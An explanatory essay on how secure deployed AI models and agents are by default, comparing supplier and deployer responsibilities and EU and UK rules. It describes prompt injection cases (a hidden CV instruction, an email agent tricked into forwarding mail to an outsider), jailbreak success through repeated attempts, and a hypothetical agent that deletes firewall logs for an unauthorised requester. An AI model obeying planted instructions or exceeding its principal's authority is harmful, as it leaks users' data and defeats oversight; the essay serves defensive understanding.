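# Default security of deployed AI models and applications

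## What it means for an AI model or application to be secure by default

An AI model or application is secure by default if it protects users from the start against the attacks its maker should expect, without their having to change any settings. The term comes from ordinary software security. In 2023, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other national agencies issued guidance that covers AI models as well as conventional software. The Australian centre's *Overview* of the guidance reserves the term for products that are "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without added charge". The guidance compares such protections to the seatbelts in a new car. The standard is modest, since it concerns common attacks and the agencies accept that even carefully designed products will still have vulnerabilities.

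Default security is harder to define for AI, because two organisations can use the same model and have almost no protections in common. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights, which are fixed by training. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access over the internet, an arrangement called a hosted model. If the developer publishes the weights (an "open-weight" model), an organisation can also run the model on machines it controls, which makes it self-hosted. In both cases, someone may then connect the model to tools with which it can act, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, and the result is called an agent.

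### Five places where a protection can sit

The innermost place to set a security default is the trained model. Developers train most models to decline harmful requests, and this behavior is part of the weights, so every copy of the model starts with it. Users cannot turn it off in a menu, but someone who has the weights can weaken it by training the model further.

A provider runs a hosted model inside a service with accounts, usage limits, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. The provider controls this service and can change it without changing the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Fable is on general release and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations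 it has vetted.

The next component is the serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. Its developers decide which network addresses it listens on when first started and whether it requires a password. They also choose default settings that seem unrelated to security, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Customers of a hosted model never see this software because the provider runs it, but an organisation that hosts its own model inherits the default configuration.

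The developer of an application or agent builds on top of the model and decides what the model reads, which tools it has, and whether a person must approve its actions. The developer usually also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's words. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat site, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A firm that builds its own product on that interface gets the model without the site's instructions. Security also varies with the type of application, sometimes greatly. VentureBeat reported from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that attacks with planted instructions failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the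 time. Over 200 attempts the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

The last layer is the organisation's own rules and network, including firewalls, access rights, isolation of sensitive machines, and policies on what staff may paste into a chat window. No AI supplier provides these, so the default is whatever the organisation or its cloud company had in place before the model was deployed. Most added controls belong either in this layer or in the application.

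### Safety and security

A language model can be safe without being secure, and vice versa. Safety commonly means that the model declines to cause harm. Security means that the system as a whole resists an adversary and protects its data and the access to it.

A model's refusal of harmful requests is separate from the security of the system that runs it. A model can refuse every harmful request while running on a server that anyone can log into, where strangers can read the company's stored conversations. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025) describes a milder failure in a real product, in which a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details. Refusal training would not have prevented that leak. Conversely, a model with no refusals can run on a well-guarded internal network, where outsiders cannot reach it or steal from it,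 but it will help any employee with anything, including harmful requests.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering attacks. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental corruption. But an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to guard against tampering. On this view, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but insecure because a hacker can take over its controls, while a medical system can be well protected against data theft but unsafe because its training left it biased.

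The two ways of separating safety from security classify misuse differently. When a chatbot refuses a criminal's request for malicious code, the refusal is commonly called a safety behaviour, but Lin and colleagues list preventing such misuse under security because the criminal intends harm. Official documents also blur the distinction. In the first edition of the joint guidance, which CISA and its partners published in April 2023, a footnote defines "safety" as protection from malicious cyber activity. A supplier's statement that a model is "safe" may therefore refer only to its refusals and not to who can reach the server.

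### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, two kinds of attack on language models that differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the provider's rules by writing an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source reaches the model, which treats it as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. The victim is usually the person the model is working for.

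*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the candidate does not need access to the recruiter's system to attempt it.

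Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and predicts what comes next. A database can keep the programmer's commands separate from the values that customers type in, and that separation fixed SQL injection, an older attack in which typed-in values ran as commands. Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of the stream, or mark the untrusted parts, and both reduce the risk. David C doubts that anything will remove it. He argues that the damage depends on the model's tools, so an operator should assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can use any tool the model can use.

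Moia and colleagues point out that the user of a plain chatbot controls everything the model receives, so an outsider has few ways to attack it. Applications and agents, however, read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote.

Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complains of people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application's prompt combines trusted and untrusted text. But according to Pillar Security, a vendor, two standard catalogues of attacks (the OWASP list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS) class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A company that advertises "prompt injection protection" may therefore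 mean protection against either kind of attack.

### Insecure defaults, misconfigurations and flaws

A stranger can get into a self-hosted model that should require a password because of an insecure default, a misconfiguration or a software flaw. It is an insecure default if the maker shipped the program with the password check off and the organisation left it off. It is a misconfiguration if the maker shipped it with the check on and an administrator turned it off, for example to get a demonstration working. It is a software flaw if the check was on but a bug let the stranger past it.

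An insecure default, a misconfiguration and a flaw all give a stranger the same access, but different people have to fix them. Only the maker can change an insecure default for all future users, although existing users can change the setting for themselves. The organisation using the product has to correct a misconfiguration. The maker has to patch a flaw, and the organisation then has to install the patch. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners observe that makers often choose permissive defaults so that features are easy to use, and that many products arrive with security controls switched off. In practice, insecure defaults and misconfigurations overlap. If a manual tells customers to set a password before going online and few of them do, the maker will call the problem a misconfiguration, while customers will blame the default.

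Prompt injection does not fit this scheme well, because no setting can eliminate it and, if David C is right, neither can a patch. An application can still have safer defaults against it by starting with few tools rather than many.

### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

Researchers report how well a system resists attack as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that in jailbreak studies this is normally the share of goals the attacker reaches, not the share of attacks that work, and a goal may count as reached if any one of many attempts succeeds. They criticize a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 answers per request in which to find a success, while another scored 31% with only one.

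The reason this matters so much is simple arithmetic. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If attempts are independent, $n$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 98% in 392. A model that refuses 99 times in 100 is therefore not dependable against someone who can spend an afternoon running scripted attempts.

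*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeating a harmful request can be enough to get an answer, without any attack technique. The researchers put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and by now old open-weight model, using the default temperature of the serving program Ollama. Asked once, the model gave no successful answer to any of them. Asked 100 times in the same words, it gave at least one successful answer to half of them according to an AI judge, and to roughly 42% according to the researchers' own informal reading. The rate was 100% under a cruder check that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, partly because the check accepted gibberish. Success rates therefore also depend on how answers are judged. For one of the jailbreak methods in the same study, the rate was 96.0% by the crude check and 2.7% by the AI judge.

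The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects the next. Often neither holds:

- Targets differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them fall to 2% of attempts and the other half never fall. The average for one attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has reached about 43% of the goals, and can never get beyond 50%.
- Attackers learn. Someone who adjusts each attempt in the light of the last refusal can do better than the formula predicts.
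- Defenders react. A provider that notices a run of failed attempts can close the account.
- Some systems give the same answer every time. With the randomness turned off, repeating an identical request gains the attacker nothing.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how attack success grows with repeated attempts when some requests are harder than others. In data on 159 harmful requests, each request followed the formula, with the gap between its chance of success and 100% shrinking exponentially. The gap for the average over all requests shrank much more slowly because a few very hard requests held the average down. It roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts cuts the gap by a constant factor. Llama 3 8B was the exception. The average success rate against it rose faster because attackers got through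 on every request within their budget, so no very hard requests were left to slow it.

The same pattern probably explains the prompt injection figures in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. When the security firm Gray Swan tested that model, which has since been superseded, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. From the single-attempt rate, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but about 99% for 100, which is much too high. The formula helps explain why a low single-attempt rate should not reassure anyone, but it is a poor way to forecast the rate at 100 attempts.

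### One model in three settings

The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* distinguishes between models on a user's own device, on an organisation's servers and at a provider, and argues that security obligations differ radically between the three. Suppose a small firm picks an open-weight model to summarise invoices. It could use the model through a provider's chat page, run it on a laptop with serving software that accepts requests only from that laptop, or put it on a server that anyone on the internet can reach and give it access to a mailbox and a command line. In both self-hosted cases, the serving software requires no password and the firm adds no protection of its own.

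| Where the protection sits | Through a provider | On the laptop | On the open server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Built-in refusals | The same refusals | The same refusals |
| Provider's service | Account login; filters, if the provider has them | None | None |
| Serving software | The provider runs and patches it | Answers only the laptop; no password | Answers anyone; no password |
| Application or agent | Chat only, no tools | Chat only, no tools | Mailbox and command line, no human approval |
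| Organisation's rules and network | The firm's existing rules for staff | The laptop's own login | No firewall in front |

The laptop has fewer protections than the provider's page, but it may still be the better place for confidential invoices because the text never leaves the machine. Its protection from strangers depends almost entirely on one setting, the address on which the software listens. An employee who changes that setting so that a colleague can connect removes most of that protection.

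If a supplier sends an invoice with a hidden instruction in it, the worst likely result on the provider's page or the laptop is a false summary, which may go unnoticed. On the open server, the model could forward the firm's mail or run a command. A stranger could also give the server orders directly. Only the model's refusals could stop them, and a request to forward some emails does not look like something a model should refuse.

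## The case for and against relying on the protections supplied

A firm that wants a model to summarise its invoices has to decide whether the protections that come with the model are enough. One view is that they are enough for ordinary uses. Another is that whoever deploys a model must always add controls, however good the supplier is. Several governments' security agencies lean towards the second view. The first rarely appears as one complete argument, but model providers, a professor of management, and a researcher best known for organising attacks on models defend parts of it.

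### Relying on the supplier

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits or turns off features through which a prompt injection could carry data out of a conversation. OpenAI built it for a small set of very security-conscious users, such as executives at prominent organisations, and says it is "not necessary for most users" (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). That statement concerns one strict setting and does not dismiss added controls in general, but the reasoning is that ordinary settings suit ordinary users and people who face unusual threats can choose more protection.

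Sander Schulhoff, who ran a competition called HackAPrompt that collected more than 600,000 hostile prompts, reaches a similar conclusion in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He argues that a company whose chatbot has no access to databases or tools need not worry about jailbreaks or prompt injection. A user who tricks the chatbot into writing something dangerous could get the same text from ChatGPT or a free open-weight model, so a filter on the company's chatbot prevents nothing. Schulhoff thinks such attacks are no concern in 99% of cases, though he gives no data for that number.

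Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, argues for relying on the supplied protections when it comes to privacy. Brian Eastwood's *How to tap AI's potential while avoiding its pitfalls in the workplace* reports that he told a business audience that privacy worries are misplaced when so many firms already keep their email and files with cloud companies. Mollick thought it was enough for employees to avoid free chatbots that train on what users type.

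The combined argument, at its strongest, is that an ordinary firm has no AI security staff, while a large provider has whole teams. The provider's safeguards improve with each release, and the firm gets the improvements without doing anything. The firm mostly uses the model for drafting and summarising, so an attacker would gain little. On this view, extra controls cost money and get in the way of work, and would only reduce a loss that is already small.

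The largest providers clearly do have specialist teams, and these teams do work that hardly any customer could do. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Staff and automated programs attack the products, and outside researchers earn rewards for reporting new attacks. Google's teams reproduce each new attack, generate variants of it, retrain their detectors on some of the variants and test on the rest. They then run simulated attacks with a defence on and off to measure how much it helps.

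But a provider's team can only work on what it can see. Dennis Schumacher, a security adviser, writes in NTT DATA's *5 misconceptions about AI security* that the most serious weaknesses often lie where the model connects to data, tools and user accounts. His employer sells assessments of such weaknesses, so he has an interest in finding them there. Still, Google's team cannot review a connector that a customer wrote last week. Defenders of the first view can fairly answer that ordinary users don't write connectors, but that argument covers only products that people use as they come. It doesn't apply to a self-hosted model, where the firm runs the service itself.

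Providers report that attacks succeed less often as their safeguards improve. Hosted customers also get fixes quickly, since Google can push some of them as a configuration change without retraining. But providers also acknowledge the limits of these protections. Gavish writes that prompt injection is not the kind of problem you "solve" and move on from. OpenAI acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry's protections do not yet fully address. It labels these features "Elevated Risk" and promises to remove the label once the defences are good enough. In Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, the label appears on the screen where a developer can give the agent network access, but somebody in the organisation still has to decide whether to do so.

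### How much is at stake in ordinary use

The first view depends most on the claim that most business use is low-stakes, and there is some evidence for it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through the company's programming interface. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent protection, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step.

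These figures don't show that added controls are unnecessary. Often a developer or customer added the restricted permissions and approval steps, and these controls may partly explain why so few of the actions are dangerous. The sample also counts actions rather than deployments, and a coding agent takes many small actions, so the figures don't show what share of deployments is risky. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. A reversible action can also do lasting harm. An agent that reads out a patient's record to the wrong person changes nothing in the database, but nobody can take the disclosure back. Anthropic itself warns that the averages can hide risky deployments.

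On the other hand, the sample leaves out everyone who uses a model without tools. Including them would presumably raise the share of use in which the model has little power to act. The claim is therefore probably right about most use, but an organisation needs to know about its own use, for which the average is a poor guide.

Employees may also change the settings that the supplier chose. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of each action, but an organisation that relies on this step depends on its employees to leave it on. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may have been supervising differently rather than less.

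### What caution costs

Mollick complains that companies treat AI as one more piece of enterprise software and hand it to people whose job is to minimise risk. In *The IT department*, an essay for The Economist, Mollick (2026) calls that department the place "where AI goes to die". He had earlier pointed out that bans drive staff to use the tools in secret, and he recalled an organisation that had used ChatGPT to write its policy banning ChatGPT. If a strict rule pushes employees from a business account onto free personal ones, the firm has fewer protections than it would have had without the rule.

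Lockdown Mode shows how much functionality strict security can take away. It limits or removes live web access, OpenAI's research and agent features, connections to other services, and file downloads. Many customers pay for the product because of these features.

It is less clear whether other controls hold companies back as much. Microsoft's *AI at work redesign first then AI just works*, a reply to Mollick, agrees with much of his diagnosis but distinguishes bureaucratic gatekeeping from identity checks, permissions and records of what agents did. Microsoft, which sells the latter, argues that companies cannot use AI on a large scale without them. At a conference covered in Fortune's *Every copilot pilot gets stuck in pilot unless companies balance data security* (2025), Brian Vecci of Varonis, a data security company, joked that every pilot project with an AI assistant stays a pilot, because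 companies run into fears about their data. Mollick would probably blame the fears for the delay, but Vecci concluded that firms have to protect the underlying data first, which implies that the delay comes from not having done so.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the best-known argument for the second view. He starts with the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, which makes prompt injection possible. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that is tricked into using its rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

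He therefore argues that organisations should concentrate on limiting what a model can do once an attack succeeds, using ordinary code that the model cannot override. He is wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly, and of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He recommends logging the model's tool use, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed attempts may reveal them. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

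Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, by which time developers had built databases into a great many websites without protecting them. David C fears that companies are now building language models into applications in the same way. He credits "better defaults and better approaches" with making SQL injection rare, which supports the first view a little, because defaults are largely the work of toolmakers. He would answer that database developers had a complete fix available, while nobody has one for prompt injection.

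David C's argument shows that relying on the model is unwise, but it does not by itself show that relying on the supplier is. If the model cannot hold the boundary, somebody has to build one outside it, and that could be the supplier. In Google's Workspace Studio, a product for automating office tasks, each automation runs under its own identity with only the permissions its task requires, so one that sends email cannot open the user's files in Google Drive. The customer gets this limit without adding anything. Google says, though, that a successful prompt injection could still reach all of the user's Gmail. The supplier enforces the limit, but the customer determines what falls within it by choosing the task.

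### What the supplier cannot know

One such premise is that a model lacks information about who is entitled to what. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives a good example. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices so that it can install updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it applies the patch and deletes the logs. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would help little here, because the only problem with the request is who made it. An administrator might ask for the same thing for good reasons.

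The model doesn't need to know who is asking, because software around it can check and let the agent do only what that person could do alone. A supplier can provide this software, but it works only if the organisation's list of permissions is correct. A supplier can't tell that a contractor has left or that a folder of salaries is open to the whole company. The agencies also describe access that is too broad from the start, such as a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

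Another of their scenarios shows how such mistakes grow. An organisation gives a purchasing agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. This seems to me the hardest of the second view's premises to answer, because the missing knowledge exists only inside the organisation.

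The last premise, that the maker of a model cannot foresee every deployment, is true, but the maker can still choose cautious settings. SecurityWeek quotes the American and British agencies telling AI providers to make the most secure option the default, and reports that providers should also warn users about risks they cannot remove. Some suppliers also know a good deal about the deployment, as Google does when it makes the model, the assistant and the mailbox.

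Cautious settings, however, only cover the product as the maker shipped it. In *On AI Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recommends a report that treats security as an emergent property of a whole system and rejects benchmarks as a measure of it. If that is right, a maker's test results cannot show the security of a combination of tools and data that the maker has never seen. The same applies to controls that a customer adds, which someone also has to test in place.

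### Shared responsibility

Official bodies mostly divide responsibility for security between supplier and customer. This approach, called shared responsibility, is familiar from cloud computing, where the provider secures the service and the customer protects its own accounts and data. In guidance on AI supply chains, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and partner agencies abroad tell organisations to discuss the division with vendors early and write it into their contracts. Schumacher includes the belief that "managed AI means the provider handles security" among the five misconceptions he describes.

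The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, works through an example in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). A prompt injection gets past the filters of a customer service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability among four parties:

- The model's developer answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
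- The cloud platform answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application's developer answers for checking inputs and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for incidents.

Without such a division, CoSAI expects each party to blame the next. But knowing who is accountable does not by itself make anyone safer. If David C is right, the model's developer can reduce the susceptibility but not remove it, and part of its responsibility is to warn people. The practical work then falls on whoever controls access to the data. The division is also less clear than CoSAI intends. It wants exactly one accountable party for each component, yet it gives agent platforms "primary" and application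 developers "supporting" responsibility for controls on tool use.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. The UK government's *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI* classifies a business that both creates and deploys a model as a "Developer" and a "System Operator". A firm that builds its own chatbot on a provider's interface takes on two of CoSAI's four shares. The invoice firm that uses a provider's chat page has only the last share, which for such a small product mostly means deciding who gets an account and what they may paste into the chat.

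### A drafting assistant and an agent with a mailbox

Separating uses by how sensitive the data is and how much the model can do resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose an employee uses a model with no tools to draft a press release, and pastes in a document that contains a planted instruction. David C's premise is fully true of this model, but it hardly matters because the worst result is a bad draft, which the employee can throw away.

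Schulhoff sees no problem with plain chatbots but does see danger in a model that can read and send the employee's email. In Schulhoff's example, the user asks the agent to read the day's messages and forward anything operational to a chief of staff. One message contains an instruction to forward mail to an outsider. The agent may obey it and still complete the original task, so the chief of staff receives the right messages and nobody notices. Anyone who knows the employee's email address can attempt this as often as they like.

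| Use | What a successful attack could do | What is left for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting from public text, no tools | Spoil a draft | Ordinary account security |
| Drafting from confidential text, no tools | Spoil a draft; expose stored chats if someone takes over the account | The same, plus rules on which accounts and data staff may use |
| Coding agent in an isolated environment, no outside data | Damage within that environment | Checking that the isolation is real |
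| Agent that reads and sends email | Leak or misuse the whole mailbox | Narrow permissions; approval before sending |

For the mailbox agent, David C favors a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to forward the user's mail, so the agent would lose that right after opening a stranger's message. This simple rule would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from forwarding messages from outsiders, which is what the user wanted. Instead, the user could approve each message, or the developer could write code that lets the agent forward mail only to the chief of staff. With that code, an attacker could at most make the agent forward the wrong messages to the chief of staff. The mailbox agent is therefore the clearest case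 for the second view, but also the case where the first view's point about the drawbacks of security measures is strongest.

A model without tools can still cause harm. In David C's CV example, a hidden line can win a candidate an interview even though the model only produces a score, because a person acts on that score. CoSAI mentions a car dealership's chatbot that a customer manipulated into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated company policy, with no attack involved. A model's power to act therefore has to include making promises and influencing the decisions of people who trust its output.

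Organisations have some choice about which side of this split they fall on. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight Institute, argues that autonomy is a deliberate design decision and need not grow with a model's capability. For example, a firm can use a very capable model without giving it access to email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That is hard to reconcile with their advice in the same document to widen an agent's access in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was less strict in July, when it advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and privileges.

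Someone has to maintain the split. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff recommended no defences for a simple chatbot, but added that a company should make sure it really is just a chatbot. A drafting assistant is no longer just a chatbot once someone connects it to a mailbox. Even the most defensible form of the first view therefore requires one added control: someone in the organisation must know what the model can access and decide who may change that access.

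### The facts in dispute

The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, and an answer to any of these questions would strengthen one side:

- Which protections are on when a customer first opens a hosted service? The first view needs the important ones to be on already, or at least easy to find.
- How long do built-in refusals hold against someone who keeps trying? If they give way quickly, rapid improvement between releases is less comforting.
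- How often do agents obey planted instructions in products that people actually use, with the supplier's safeguards on?
- How many self-hosted models can strangers reach because of the settings that the software came with?
- Do added controls work well enough to justify their cost? Schulhoff thinks filters are close to useless and permissions are worth the effort, so the answer may differ from one control to the next.
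- Are the organisations that add nothing the ones with little to lose, or do they include firms with sensitive data that believe the model will protect them?

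## The view that makers should ship safe settings, and what codes and laws ask

A third view starts from the expectation that many organisations won't add their own controls, even when told to. Most users never change a default, so whoever sets it in effect decides how secure the product is for nearly everyone who uses it, and should answer for the result.

The best-known statement of this view is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), nonbinding joint guidance on secure defaults from CISA and other national agencies. CISA urges manufacturers to put security first from the design phase. The agencies also want security to come before new features and speed to market, according to Industrial Cyber's *Working on shifting balance of cybersecurity risk*.

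### Cost and competence

Made-up numbers can illustrate the argument that safe defaults save work overall. Suppose 10,000 firms install a program that by default accepts connections from anyone, and each firm needs two hours to find and change the setting. Securing all of them would take 20,000 hours, and many firms will never do it because they don't know the setting exists. The maker could change the default once, in perhaps a day. If 5% of the firms need the open setting, those 500 firms would need 1,000 hours in total to turn it back on.

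A firm quickly finds out that a setting is too strict, because a colleague can't connect. If the setting is too loose, everything works, and the firm may find out only after a break-in.

The maker is also more competent to choose safe settings, because it wrote the program and knows what each setting exposes, while customers often don't. One of the two main reasons the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives for regulating is that users lack the understanding and information to choose secure products or use them securely. Buyers who can't tell a secure product from an insecure one also won't pay more for the secure one, so makers have little commercial reason to make their products secure.

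The joint guidance applies the same reasoning to manuals. Makers often publish a "hardening guide", a list of settings that customers should tighten after installation. The agencies observe that many organisations have never heard of these guides, and that attackers can read them as a list of weak points. They recommend that makers instead ship the product locked down, with a "loosening guide" that explains which settings a customer may relax and what risk each change brings.

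In December 2023 CISA applied the argument to preset passwords, urging manufacturers in an alert to eliminate them and to "take ownership of customer security outcomes", according to JD Supra. The agencies rely more on experience than on measurement here. They don't say what share of users keep a default, and that share probably varies a lot between settings.

### Two voluntary texts written for AI

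The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary, so its "shall" requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. Most of the duties fall on "Developers", who create or adapt a model or system, and "System Operators", who deploy one. Both have to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure" and that, when a system connects to other systems, its permissions are "only provided as required for functionality". Developers also have to assess the security of everything they release and tell System Operators about any threat they cannot resolve, a duty that matters most for prompt injection.

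No provision of the code mentions default settings. The closest one requires organisations to consider the security risks whenever they introduce or change a setting. Another calls for Developers to manage the risk from functions a product doesn't need, such as image handling in a system that only reads text. A Developer who took both seriously would probably choose safe defaults, but the code doesn't explicitly require them.

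The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which turned it first into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the code's 13 principles and nearly all of its wording and, like the code, does not address defaults. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. That deadline put no duty on AI companies. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard.

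The standard could still affect providers through contracts. It tells organisations that work with an external provider to check that provider's security, and says they should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity, so a large customer could make passing an assessment a condition of buying. A small firm that signs up on a provider's website lacks the bargaining power to do this.

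### A law that requires secure defaults

Unlike the two AI texts, the Cyber Resilience Act requires that products "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration". It covers hardware and software that people can connect to a device or network. Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. Manufacturers are responsible for complying, and fines for breaking the Act's essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

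The clause applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A manufacturer and a business customer can also agree on different settings for a product made specially for that customer. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) interpret this exception narrowly, so a customer-management platform sold to many businesses is not tailor-made just because each gets minor adjustments. A manufacturer also cannot justify a weak default by its own tolerance for risk. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that the manufacturer has to measure risk against the level of security that the Act requires, without regard to cost or commercial strategy. The UK code, in contrast, lets System Operators choose controls according to the controls' cost and the operators' own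 "corporate risk tolerance".

As of December 2026, the secure-by-default duty does not yet apply, and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline sets full application for 11 December 2027. Only the reporting duties have started, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now notify the authorities of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first deadline of 24 hours. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that this includes products already on the market. The technical standards for compliance are running late. In July the Commission proposed delaying the 2026 drafting deadlines by two months, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports. Another batch of standards is due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the secure-by-default duty begins.

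The larger limit for AI is that the Act covers products and mostly not services. Orrick notes that the Act regularly excludes software that users only access remotely, so a chatbot in a browser is probably not covered. But the same provider's phone app is a product, and the European Union treats a manufacturer's remote service as part of the product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The model therefore seems to be covered when people use it through the app but not through the website. If an unrelated company builds an app on that model, the model service is probably not covered, because the app's maker did not develop it. Larger cloud providers do have security duties under a separate EU directive, but those concern how they manage risk as organisations.

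It is also unclear whether published weights count as a product. The Act defines software as computer code, which fits a program for running models better than a file of numbers. Even if weights count, the requirement for a secure default is hard to read as a requirement for built-in refusals, because the Act concerns the security of the product and its users.

Prompt injection is a harder problem under the Act, which also bars products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", again subject to the risk assessment. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" that an attacker can exploit, and an email agent's tendency to obey instructions in a stranger's message looks like one. The Act more likely requires makers to contain the damage than bans all such agents, though a literal reading would ban them. According to Orrick, a manufacturer that cannot adequately address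 a risk by other means may have to change the product's design, functionality or intended purpose. For an email agent, that could mean asking the user before it sends anything. The Commission has said it may issue guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together, which could settle the question.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and where appropriate their makers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't mention default settings, but a system that anyone could log into and alter would be very unlikely to meet these requirements.

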